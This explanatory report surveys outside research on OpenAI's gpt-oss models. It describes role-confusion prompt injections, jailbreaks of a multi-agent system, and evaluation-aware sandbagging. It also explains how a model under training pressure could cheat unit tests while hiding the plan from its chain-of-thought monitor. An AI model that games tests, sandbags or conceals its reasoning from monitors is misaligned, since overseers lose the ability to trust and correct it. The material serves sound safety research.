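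Userness predicted an attack's success even after Ye and colleagues controlled for the role each presentation named. They added this control because presentations that attribute the command to the user might be better attacks regardless of userness. In their regression, userness has a coefficient of 6.01, so a rise of 10 percentage points in userness multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8. An attack that works 10 percent of the time would then work about 17 percent of the time.

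### Is role confusion the cause?

Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer, repeated the main experiments on 20b with one consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. He then pointed out a second explanation that fits them. The style of the text could cause the compliance by some other route and raise the probe score as a side effect. In that case, the score would predict compliance without measuring its cause.

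Two of his findings favour this explanation. Among attacks written in the same style, the probe score no longer predicted which would succeed. About 95 percent of the difference in activations between the stylised and reworded versions lay outside the directions that the probe measures.

Mogford also tried to settle the matter by changing 20b's activations instead of the text. Pushing them towards or away from the reasoning role barely changed how often the model complied. But pushing them in a direction derived by contrasting successful and failed attacks made little difference either, so the method was probably too weak to reveal any cause. He then replaced the activations for the stylised text with those for the reworded text, and compliance fell from 75 to 25 percent, but random changes of the same size reduced it just as much. He used only 16 harmful requests, so a small effect would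 have been hard to detect.

One of the paper's authors replied that these results broadly matched the team's own. He wrote that the probe measures a consequence of the model's internal sense of role and isn't a means of controlling it. He conceded that other explanations are harder to rule out in the fabricated-reasoning experiment, because rewording changes many things at once. He based his case for a causal link mainly on the web page experiment, where the command was always the same. In his view, anything that raised both the command's Userness and its success would therefore have to be role perception or a component of it.

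That argument also has to assume that the presentation affects compliance only through the perceived role. But formatting that imitates the start of a new message could also, for example, make a command stand out in a long page. For now, a high probe score is good evidence that an attack on 20b is likely to work, and role confusion is a plausible but unproven explanation.

### What carries over to OpenAI's hosted models

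The evidence for o4-mini and GPT-5 is entirely behavioural. Fabricated reasoning worked on both, and rewording it greatly reduced its success on every model tested, by an average of 51 percentage points. Role confusion would produce this pattern, but Ye and colleagues could not probe either model to check, because probing requires access to the weights. Mogford's attempts to change the activations also required that access, but the attacks did not.

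20b was also convenient to probe. In a plain-language account of the work, last updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues wrote that the model separates all the roles unusually clearly. The other models they tried distinguished user from assistant well, but fewer clearly separated reasoning from the other roles.

The same account reports that leading closed models can now mostly resist fabricated reasoning, apparently because they have learned to treat reasoning that doesn't sound like theirs as suspect. Ye and colleagues regard this as a poor fix. The models still judge reasoning by its style, so an attacker can keep adjusting the style until it passes. And a model that treats its own reasoning as suspect may not act on it, which would make its chain of thought less reliable for people who monitor it for signs of misbehaviour.

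Ye and colleagues did not attribute the change to the contest, and they reported no fix to gpt-oss itself. They suggested that software could compare each passage's label with its probe score and flag mismatches before the model responds. People who run gpt-oss themselves could try this because they can read its activations, but it is still untested.

### The same model working as an agent

Wicaksono and colleagues, the winning team from University College London and Holistic AI, looked for failures that appear when 20b is part of a larger system. They drew 50 harmful objectives at random from HarmBench and kept the 38 that 20b refused when asked directly. GPT-4o-mini then attacked 20b on each objective, revising its request after every refusal for up to four rounds. 20b complied with 15 of the 38, or 39 percent. All 15 successful attacks used role-play or claims of authority, and none used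 logical argument.

Wicaksono and colleagues then built a sales assistant for online shops out of six agents, all running on 20b. A main agent talked to the user, a manager compiled reports, and four specialists analysed matters such as revenue and orders. The agents could run code, search the web and search a document store. Four ordinary user requests produced 29 calls to the model, and the team recorded the full context of each call so that they could attack 20b at any point in the work.

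They first inserted the 15 successful attacks into these contexts. On average, the attacks worked 57 percent of the time as user messages, 42 percent as model messages and 40 percent as tool output. Success also varied by context, from 13 percent in one to 87 percent in another.

The advantage of user messages suggests that labels have some influence on what 20b does, though less than style has. The comparison is rough because Wicaksono and colleagues tried tool messages in only some of the contexts.

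Attacks that had all worked on the standalone model succeeded 57 percent of the time in the agent setting. Wicaksono and colleagues had selected these attacks because each had worked once, and an attack that works once may fail the next time by chance. They saw this later when they reused successful attacks in the same agent contexts and the success rate fell by 50 to 80 percent. Without a second run on the standalone model, it's impossible to tell how much of the initial fall came from the agent setting.

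Wicaksono and colleagues took 15 of the 23 objectives that the standalone model had resisted and attacked 20b again inside the agent system, this time giving GPT-4o-mini the full context and five rounds. On average, these attacks succeeded 46 percent of the time when the model was using a tool and 37 percent of the time elsewhere. Handing work to another agent was the riskiest step, with a success rate of up to 67 percent, or 10 of the 15 objectives. The length of the context made no clear difference.

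Wicaksono and colleagues called these weaknesses "agentic-only", but their experiment doesn't fully establish that. Each objective got one run of four rounds against the standalone model, but five rounds in each of 29 contexts in the agent system, which gave it far more chances to succeed. Luck could also play a part. If every objective had the same 39 percent chance of succeeding in any run, a second run on the standalone model would succeed on about 39 percent of the objectives that failed in the first, which is close to the rates in the agent system. But the objectives that failed were probably harder than average, so the agent setting may well have made 20b more vulnerable. Repeating the standalone attacks with the same number of attempts would measure any difference.

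Wicaksono and colleagues also set 20b to low reasoning effort, which they acknowledged could weaken its refusals, since the model has less room to reason about safety rules. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the attacks and judged the results. The scoring was strict, counting only responses rated 10 out of 10 for harmfulness, but a single automated judge can make the same mistake repeatedly. Ye and colleagues also relied on an AI judge, but in their comparison of attacks on agents they tried other judges, which classified all 200 transcripts identically.

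Holistic AI credited the team with "cross-model validation" in its prize announcement, but the paper covers only gpt-oss-20b and one sales assistant. It therefore can't show that agents in general are easier to attack.

Wicaksono and colleagues could have run nearly all of the experiment without the weights, using a hosted copy of 20b that accepts a full message history. The experiment led to no known fix. They tested no defences, and mainly recommended that developers test the whole agent system as well as the model. Because success varied so much from one step to the next, that advice is sound even if the agent effect turns out to be smaller than they reported.

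### Behaviour that changes under evaluation

Nils Durner, who blogs as ndurner, found what he called "evaluation-aware" inconsistency in gpt-oss-20b. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, all its other safety results are harder to interpret. The judges called this part of his submission "particularly interesting work in evaluation-aware sandbagging".

Inconsistency alone doesn't prove sandbagging. A prompt that mentions an evaluation also differs from an everyday request in wording and tone, and either could change the response. Durner himself also studied how the social register of a request affects whether 20b refuses it. To demonstrate sandbagging, a researcher would need to show that 20b can do the task, does worse when it has reason to think it is being tested, and does worse because of that belief.

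Results varied so much between hosts and runs that ndurner thought definite conclusions about gpt-oss were hard to reach. He used GPT-5 to help choose statistical methods, and as a result dropped some findings that had looked significant. He also ran 20b on his own hardware, where he had to work around a fault that made its text degenerate over several turns. Ye and colleagues had a similar problem when 20b and GPT-5 nano got stuck reasoning endlessly on certain requests. Faults like these can look like changes in the model's behaviour, especially if hosting companies handle them differently.

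Access to the weights helped here mainly by letting researchers control the test conditions. They can show by prompting alone that a model's answers change, but with their own copy they can fix the version and settings and publish everything others need to repeat the test. Durner planned to release his prompts, code and random seeds for this purpose.

ndurner also found that 20b follows the instruction hierarchy unreliably, which agrees with OpenAI's scores, and that it can leak material from documents an application gives it. He presented these leaks alongside the work on evaluation in his talk at the October workshop. They are the only problem for which he described a remedy, which is to rewrite an application's instructions with AI assistance to make leaks less likely. This protects that particular application but doesn't change the model.

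Shuo Chen's team from MCML focused on ways to bypass safeguards that depend on a model's reasoning. The team said it wanted to help developers build alignment methods that don't depend on a particular conversation template. Ye and colleagues reached a related conclusion from model activations, finding that a role label provides little security if the model can recognise the same role from the writing alone.

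## Research on the models' reasoning text and internal workings

OpenAI's most specific research claim was that gpt-oss would let others study chain-of-thought monitoring, because OpenAI had not trained the models to make their reasoning look acceptable. Outside teams have since measured how readable, complete and accurate that reasoning is. Others have used the weights to study the models' activations and expert subnetworks.

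### Why OpenAI left the reasoning unsupervised

Before the release, OpenAI tested monitoring on a reasoning model that was still in training. The model received a partly written software project and had to make it pass all its unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of code. A second model, the monitor, read the first model's chain of thought, edits and final output. OpenAI found the monitor very good at flagging attempts to get around the tests. During training, the reasoning model discovered two ways of cheating that affected nearly all the exercises.

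A cheating model reveals its plan in its reasoning because the reasoning influences what it writes next. *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's paper on these experiments, gives the example of a model that writes that a task seems hard and that it will try to skip some of the tests. After writing this, the model is more likely to produce code that skips the tests than a genuine fix. Writing the plan down helps the model carry it out and leaves a record for the monitor.

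OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought of either gpt-oss model. In the model card, it cited its own earlier research, which found that models under such pressure could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving. Suppose that, during training, a model gets 1 point for passing the tests and loses 0.5 if a monitor finds cheating in its chain of thought. On a task too hard to solve properly, an honest attempt scores 0, cheating after writing down the plan scores 0.5, and cheating without mentioning it scores 1. Training favours the highest-scoring behaviour, so it pushes the model towards cheating without writing down the plan.

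OpenAI also wrote in the launch announcement that 120b reliably follows system instructions in its output but "will often explicitly disobey instructions in its CoT". If so, 120b may be poor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which would help anyone monitoring it. OpenAI's evidence was the short conversation in which 120b had to avoid the word "5". That rule was about what the model could say, and 120b may not have applied it to its private reasoning. A better test would tell the model to keep something out of its chain of thought.

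### What outsiders have to take on trust

Nobody outside OpenAI can check how the company trained the models' reasoning, because it released neither the training code nor the rewards. Researchers can't determine this from the reasoning text alone either, because a chain of thought that shows no bad intentions could come from a model that has none or from one that has learned not to mention them.

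OpenAI also did not explain how the rest of its account fits with its use of deliberative alignment to teach gpt-oss to refuse. That method works through the chain of thought, so it must shape the reasoning to some degree. OpenAI probably meant that it never rewarded or penalised the models for the content of their reasoning.

A company can also be wrong about whether it has trained against a model's chain of thought. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in preventing such training. OpenAI later built a system to search its past training runs for these mistakes and found some. During the training of several recent models, some of the graders, which are language models that score each attempt, had access to the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4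 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of attempts.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed about the same during the affected training. Redwood mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, but described a scenario that this evidence could not rule out. If a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, the penalty would affect 15 attempts in every million. (Redwood's post gives ten times that figure, apparently in error.) Over a very large training run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the desire, and the monitorability score might not change. Redwood wrote that OpenAI's argument would be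 "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed that the company reports its evidence selectively.

The review covers later models, not gpt-oss. But OpenAI discovered these errors only once it had a tool for finding them, so its August 2025 statement about gpt-oss could have been sincere but mistaken.

Redwood also pointed out that training can affect the reasoning indirectly. Rewarding a model's answers can change how it reasons, and a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit that model's habits. OpenAI first trained gpt-oss on example responses whose origin it has not disclosed, then rewarded it for its answers in a long stage of reinforcement learning, so both effects could have occurred even with "no direct supervision" of the reasoning.

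Researchers can measure how easy gpt-oss is to monitor, but they cannot show that this is because OpenAI trained it without supervising its reasoning. For that they would need a second gpt-oss that differed only in having had its reasoning supervised. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outsiders access to models' reasoning and publish four indicators of how natural and faithful it is and how well monitors work on it. The paper's audit found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. Outsiders do have access to gpt-oss's reasoning and can take some of these measurements themselves.

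### Is the reasoning readable and complete?

A monitor can only use reasoning that it can understand and that contains the steps behind the answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured both properties in gpt-oss-120b and four other models. They defined legibility as whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning, and coverage as whether the reasoning contains everything that person would need to reach the same answer.

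Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. A chain loses points for legibility if it switches to another language or becomes gibberish, and for coverage if it leaves out important steps. Wrong turns don't lower either score. To check the grader, Emmons and colleagues damaged good chains in known ways, such as encoding the text or deleting the most important step, and the relevant score fell each time.

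They used hard questions from four collections, including GPQA and AIME, because a model can answer an easy question without reasoning and then write a justification that had no part in finding the answer. They also graded only the chains that led to correct answers, since a confused model writes confused text. Converted to percentages, the average scores were:

| | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
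| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

Emmons and colleagues considered most of these differences negligible. That seems right for legibility, but the difference in coverage is larger than it looks from the scores. 120b's score of 96.7 percent is an average of 3.87 points out of 4. If every imperfect chain lost one point, about 13 in 100 of 120b's chains would be missing something, compared with 2 or 3 in 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the imperfect chains lost more than a point each, there would be fewer of them, but with bigger gaps. The grader found that some of 120b's chains never mentioned or supported the final solution.

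The comparison between companies is less certain, because a Gemini model did the grading. Emmons and colleagues repeated it with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader and got similar results, but both graders could be biased toward the way Gemini models write. The models also solved different questions, so the grader scored each model's reasoning on a somewhat different set.

High scores here mean that 120b's reasoning is usable under normal conditions. Emmons and colleagues did not test models that were trying to evade a monitor. They also did not try to measure faithfulness, which is whether the text matches the computation that produced the answer, and which is harder to test.

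### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Researchers can test one aspect of faithfulness by giving a model a reason to change its answer and seeing whether it mentions that reason. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on gpt-oss-120b and 11 other open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

Each model answered every question first without a hint, then again with each of six hints that all pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in a previous conversation. Three others presented it as part of the question's metadata, as what the automated grader expected, or as information from someone who had broken into the answer key. The sixth had no text and moved the wrong answer to the top of the list.

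Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the wrong one the hint suggested. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought had acknowledged relying on the hint:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

If a hint changes 100 answers and the model acknowledges it in 85 of them, the rate is 85 percent. Young also used another classifier, which searched for telltale phrases and sent the unclear cases to a panel of three models. These are the results for some of the 12 models, in percent:

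| | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 82.6 | 69.7 |

120b ranked second for disclosure with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier and fifth with the other classifier, so its exact rank means little, but it was well above average with both. Its median reasoning length was 951 tokens, the second-shortest of the 12 models, so more text doesn't necessarily mean more disclosure.

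120b did worse on one hint than the average suggests. When the hint was that it had already given this answer in an earlier conversation, it acknowledged the influence only 16.7 percent of the time. The other models also did badly on this hint, and the average for all the models, including 120b, was 35.5 percent. The sample is small, at 650 cases across all the models, or about 54 per model. Still, a monitor that relied on 120b's reasoning would probably miss most cases in which the model chose an answer because it had been told it gave that answer before. The models acknowledged rule-breaking more often, mentioning the stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time on average.

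Using a simpler keyword count, Young found that 120b mentioned the hint in 93.0 percent of its chains of thought and 0.0 percent of its final answers. Young interpreted such gaps as models suppressing what they know. But the prompt asked for exactly one answer to a multiple-choice question, so the model may have omitted the hint simply because it replied with the answer alone. Either way, a monitor that read only 120b's final answers would have caught none of these cases.

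The absolute rates depend heavily on how the hints are worded. An earlier study, whose method Young followed, found a rate of 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, about half of Young's 74.8 percent. Young thought his more explicit hints were one likely reason, along with a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The hints were also visible in the prompt, and a model that discloses them might not disclose a goal of its own.

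Young's experiment required 120b's full chain of thought but not a copy of its weights, because Young used the model through OpenRouter, which sells access to hosted models. Emmons and colleagues had to limit their comparison to models whose internal reasoning they could see, and gpt-oss was the only OpenAI model in either study. The results may not carry over to newer models. According to Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, OpenAI researchers have reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the datasets it uses to measure monitorability, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) announced in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Outsiders can now run many of the same tests on gpt-oss.

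### Reading the answer before the reasoning gets there

Access to the weights also lets researchers compare what a model writes with the information already in its activations. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its activations partway through the chain of thought. They also interrupted the reasoning at various points to force an answer, and tested whether a monitor could work out the final answer from the text so far.

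The probes could read the final answer far earlier than the monitor could, especially on easy MMLU questions that mostly require recall. On those questions, the models were often already strongly confident in an answer but kept writing as if still working it out, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. On hard GPQA questions that take several steps, they found more genuine reasoning, in which the answer emerged as the model wrote. This supports Emmons and colleagues' decision to grade only hard tasks.

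Some of the apparent hesitation is real. The models backtracked or wrote that they had just realised something almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large shift in the expected answer. By stopping the model once a probe was confident, Boppana and colleagues also cut the number of tokens by up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

Performative reasoning isn't necessarily deceptive, since a model that learned to reason at length on hard problems may do the same on easy ones. But it limits how well people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning, because the model can settle on an answer well before the text shows it. A probe could give an earlier warning, but only to someone with access to the model's activations.

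### Testing whether 20b behaves differently in tests

Evaluation awareness could undermine any of the measurements above, because a model that recognises it is being tested may reason more carefully or openly than usual. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one frontier model was misaligned because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

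ndurner's contest entry on this subject ran into results that varied between hosting companies and between runs. The researchers behind *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) avoided the first problem by running 20b on their own computer, with a single RTX 4090 gaming card. They gave the model pairs of prompts, one written like a test and the other like a request from real use, at both medium and high reasoning effort. Software then scored the responses for accuracy, refusals, hedging, length and whether the model followed the required format. The researchers reported failures that depended on the incentives in the prompt.

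They also fixed every source of randomness, so repeating a run on that machine gave exactly the same output. This makes their results unusually easy to check, but an exact repeat doesn't show whether other random choices would give different responses.

As in ndurner's work, when 20b changes its behaviour it could be reacting to the wording rather than to being tested, and prompts alone can't fully separate the two. Researchers have reduced evaluation-aware behaviour in a language model by editing its activations, and the public weights allow the same experiment on gpt-oss.

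### How sparse autoencoders work

The probes described so far detect something the researcher has chosen in advance, such as the model's answer or, in the work on role confusion, the perceived speaker. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find out what is in the activations without first choosing what to look for.

At each layer, gpt-oss represents a token as a list of 2,880 numbers. The model has to represent far more than 2,880 concepts, so it spreads each one over many numbers, which it also uses for other concepts. Researchers call this superposition. It works because only a few concepts matter for any one token, but as a result a single number rarely has a clear meaning.

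An SAE is a small separate network that tries to undo the mixing. It converts the list of activations, x, into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂z + b

The SAE learns the numbers in W₁, W₂, b and c. TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the sum of the squared differences between x and the rebuilt list x̂. Because each token gets only a few non-zero entries, the SAE rebuilds x most accurately if each entry stands for something that often occurs as a unit. These entries are called features.

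Researchers work out what a feature means by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what those passages have in common, usually with a language model's help. One feature might be active on the names of spices and another on medical conditions.

An outside researcher trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers and put them on Hugging Face for other groups to build on. Each SAE has 131,072 features, about 45 per activation dimension, of which 64 or 128 are active on a typical token.

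### What the experts in gpt-oss-20b respond to

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used those SAEs to study how the routers in 20b choose experts. Earlier researchers had looked in other models for experts that specialize in a subject, such as medicine or mathematics, and mostly failed to find them. Such specialization would let anyone tell roughly what a model was doing by watching which experts it used.

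Lasy and colleagues proposed that each expert handles a collection of narrow, unrelated topics. They reasoned that related topics tend to appear together and could interfere with one another if one expert had to handle them at the same time, whereas unrelated topics seldom appear together and can share an expert with less interference.

The other reason comes from training. Developers usually push the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, so that none goes unused. If a model processes only a few documents on a few subjects at a time, an even spread forces the router to divide each subject among many experts. The strength of this effect depends on how much text the model processes in each training step. OpenAI never reported that figure for gpt-oss, so outsiders can't check this explanation for 20b.

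To test their idea, Lasy and colleagues estimated which SAE features most influenced whether the router would choose each expert, and kept the top 20 per expert. A language model described each feature, and software sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered a single topic, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, each expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average.

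Chance alone would give a higher number. A random feature misses any given cluster with probability 49/50, so 20 random features all miss it with probability (49/50)^20, or about 67 percent. They would therefore land in about a third of the 50 clusters:

50 × (1 − (49/50)^20) ≈ 16.6

The experts are thus more coherent than a random assortment but far from specialised in one subject. The exact figure depends on the number of clusters, and one cluster per expert is a demanding version of the rival theory. But 11.3 is also far above the roughly 1.6 clusters each expert would have if the router divided 50 clusters neatly among the layer's 32 experts. Lasy and colleagues also found that each expert received roughly the same mix of text sources as the whole test collection, which would be surprising if the experts divided the work by subject.

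They then tried to describe in plain language what each expert responds to. For each of an expert's 45 most influential features, they collected two sets of passages where the feature was active, one where the router chose the expert and one where it did not. Claude Sonnet 5 read both sets and wrote one description. One description combined instructions in the C programming language with herbs and spices, and another combined medical conditions with electronic components.

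To score a description, they gave it to a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, along with 100 new passages that had certain tokens highlighted. In 15 of them the router had sent the highlighted tokens to the expert, and in the other 85 it had not used the expert at all. The scoring model had to tell which were which. Lasy and colleagues reported the result as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found):

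F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A scorer that answers "yes" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.15, which gives an F1 of 0.26. That is the baseline for judging the other scores:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Expert Impact AutoInterp, an earlier method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
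| Description written from passages sent to the expert | 0.42 | not reported |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The lists of common tokens that earlier researchers had used barely beat answering "yes" every time. RouterInterp did about 65 percent better than the lists on 20b. Part of that gain came from having a language model write a description at all. Using SAE features added about 18 percent to the best result without them. The descriptions capture part of what the router does but still miss a lot. When the scoring model answered "yes" using them, it was right only about 47 percent of the time, and it found 64 percent of the true cases.

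The evaluation matters as much as the method. The scores first reported for Expert Impact AutoInterp were above 0.8 for most experts, but half of the test passages were true cases, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67.

A language model did the scoring, but in a small trial, people agreed with it about as often as they agreed with one another. The SAEs are a bigger limitation. In layer 16 of 20b, their reconstructions missed around a fifth of the variation in the activations, and the features predicted routing worst in that layer. The researchers also tested only two fairly small models, and 120b has four times as many experts per layer as 20b.

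Lasy and colleagues cited other work in which switching off a few experts turned a model's refusals on or off. If experts in gpt-oss have many unrelated functions, switching off one involved in refusals could damage abilities that have nothing to do with safety. Someone monitoring the model also couldn't learn much from seeing that a particular expert was active.

### Practical obstacles

Expert routing makes gpt-oss harder to study than a model that uses all its parameters on every token. On average, each expert processes one token in eight in 20b and one in 32 in 120b, so a researcher needs about 32 million tokens of text to observe a typical 120b expert processing a million. A small edit to the activations can also abruptly replace one expert with another, so an experiment meant to change one feature may change much more.

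An SAE applied to a whole layer's output also receives only the sum of the four experts' outputs. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) tried to fix this in Google's Gemma 4 by giving each expert its own small set of features. This captured 51.8 percent of the variation in the experts' outputs, compared with 48.1 percent for a set of equal size that did not depend on which expert had run. The paper tested one layer and did not check whether the features were easier for people to understand, so the benefit for a model like gpt-oss is still uncertain.

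The compressed weights also make the models harder to study. In the MXFP4 format, each weight has 4 bits of its own and shares an 8-bit scaling factor with 31 neighbouring weights, for an average of 4.25 bits. This makes the model efficient to run, but many research methods work backwards through the network to calculate how much each part influenced the output, and standard software for that is designed for ordinary numbers. Researchers can unpack the weights to 16 bits without losing any information, but 20b then takes up about 42 gigabytes, too much for a 24-gigabyte gaming card, and 120b needs several data-centre processors.

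Outside researchers also lack gpt-oss's base model and original training text. For the SAE in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI used the base version of GPT-4o and documents from its pre-training data. It then applied the same SAE, which has 2.1 million features, to later versions of the model to see which features became more or less active after further training. Outsiders can't do this for the training that turned gpt-oss into an assistant. Someone has reconstructed an approximate base model from gpt-oss-20b, but it is not a reliable substitute for the original.

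Lasy and colleagues studied both OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. OLMoE's developers had published its training data, so the team could train SAEs on the same text the model had learned from. They couldn't do this for gpt-oss-20b because its training data wasn't public. Their descriptions of OLMoE's experts were also more accurate, though they attributed this to OLMoE's simpler routing and its smaller, more precise SAEs.

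### What the released files can reveal about the training data

Outsiders can still look for traces of the training data in the files OpenAI released, including the tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Software builds such a vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the adjacent pairs that occur most often in a sample of text. A long or peculiar phrase with its own token must have been common in that sample. But OpenAI took nearly all of this vocabulary from the tokenizer for GPT-4o and o4-mini, and added tokens for the harmony format. An odd phrase in it is evidence about the text OpenAI used to build the older tokenizer, and gpt-oss may never have trained on that text.

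The token embeddings, which are the lists of 2,880 numbers that the model looks up when it reads each token, are a better source. Training adjusts a token's embedding mainly when that token appears in the text. The embedding of a token that the model rarely or never saw stays close to its starting values or shrinks towards zero, depending on the training method. Researchers can therefore compare embeddings to estimate which tokens gpt-oss saw often, without running the model. The whole table has about 579 million numbers, which a laptop can handle.

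This method can support a conclusion such as "the training text probably included this phrase", but not much more. An embedding doesn't show which document a phrase came from, or whether the model saw it in pre-training or later. A spam phrase might come from spam or from a list of phrases to block. Most dangerous biological knowledge consists of ordinary words in particular combinations, and those words have well-trained embeddings whether or not the model was trained on that knowledge. The method therefore can't show how well OpenAI's biology filter worked, or whether the training data included the questions from a safety test.

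## Research and tools made by training the weights further

The Apache licence lets anyone retrain gpt-oss and publish the result. OpenAI did so on 29 October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of each gpt-oss model fine-tuned to sort content according to a written policy. Outside researchers have mostly retrained gpt-oss to study how training goes wrong, and one tried to undo part of OpenAI's work.

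### OpenAI's policy classifier

Websites and AI companies use classifiers to decide whether a post or a chatbot's reply breaks their rules. To build one, a developer usually labels thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and trains a model on them. The classifier learns the rules only from these examples, so the developer must retrain it when the rules change.

gpt-oss-safeguard takes the rules as part of its input. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the launch announcement, a developer gives the model a policy and the content to check. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict. Suppose a gaming forum bans instructions for cheating but allows complaints about cheaters, and a user posts the name of a cheating tool and asks the moderators to block it. The model might note in its chain of thought that the post doesn't explain how to use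 the tool, then mark it as allowed. A moderator who disagrees can read the reasoning, reword the policy and run the post through the same model again.

OpenAI had developed this approach for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that it trained by rewarding a model for reaching the same judgements as human experts. It uses Safety Reasoner to check the output of products such as Sora 2, its video generator. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16 percent of total computing power.

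The technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), compares the new models with Safety Reasoner, the original gpt-oss models and gpt-5-thinking, a much larger hosted model. The scores are in percent:

| | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
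| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The numbers in the first column are low because of how OpenAI scored the test. Each model received several policies at once and got credit for a piece of content only if its verdict was right under every one of them. If a model judges each policy correctly with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all k policies right with probability

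q^k

OpenAI did not report how many policies it used. If there were five, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each would score 47 percent, and one that was right 80 percent of the time would score 33 percent. These are close to the actual scores of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the original 120b, respectively. Exact-match scoring therefore makes every model look less accurate than it is on a single policy, and can turn a modest difference between models into a large one.

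Fine-tuning raised multi-policy accuracy by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller, and improved both models' scores on the other two tests by 2.5 to 4.2 points. OpenAI found it especially surprising that such small models beat gpt-5-thinking on the multi-policy test. But gpt-oss-safeguard-20b led by only 0.4 points, and gpt-5-thinking did better than both safeguard models on ToxicChat, a public benchmark of real users' messages to a chatbot. Outsiders can repeat the tests on public data but not the multi-policy test, which is internal to OpenAI.

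OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every post is slow and takes a lot of computing power. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner.

### Testers, prototypes and shared policies

Four outside organisations tested gpt-oss-safeguard before its release: the chat platform Discord, SafetyKit, Tomoro and ROOST, which builds open tools for online safety. At the launch, ROOST opened an online community where people who moderate content can share policies and test results.

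On 8 December 2025, ROOST, OpenAI and Hugging Face held a one-day hackathon in San Francisco for 75 people from technology companies, universities and non-profits. *Open Collaboration in Action*, the organisers' account by Chang, Jernite and Shen, describes some of the projects. One team built an assistant for staff who review users' appeals. Another applied complex policies to speech transcripts to look for signs of distress, and a third tested policies and prompts in languages other than English for use in humanitarian aid. Participants also asked gpt-oss-safeguard whether controversial statements were "good" without giving it a policy, to see what preferences of its own it would apply. This is a useful check because the classifier is supposed to follow other people's rules. The account gives no accuracy figures for any of these prototypes.

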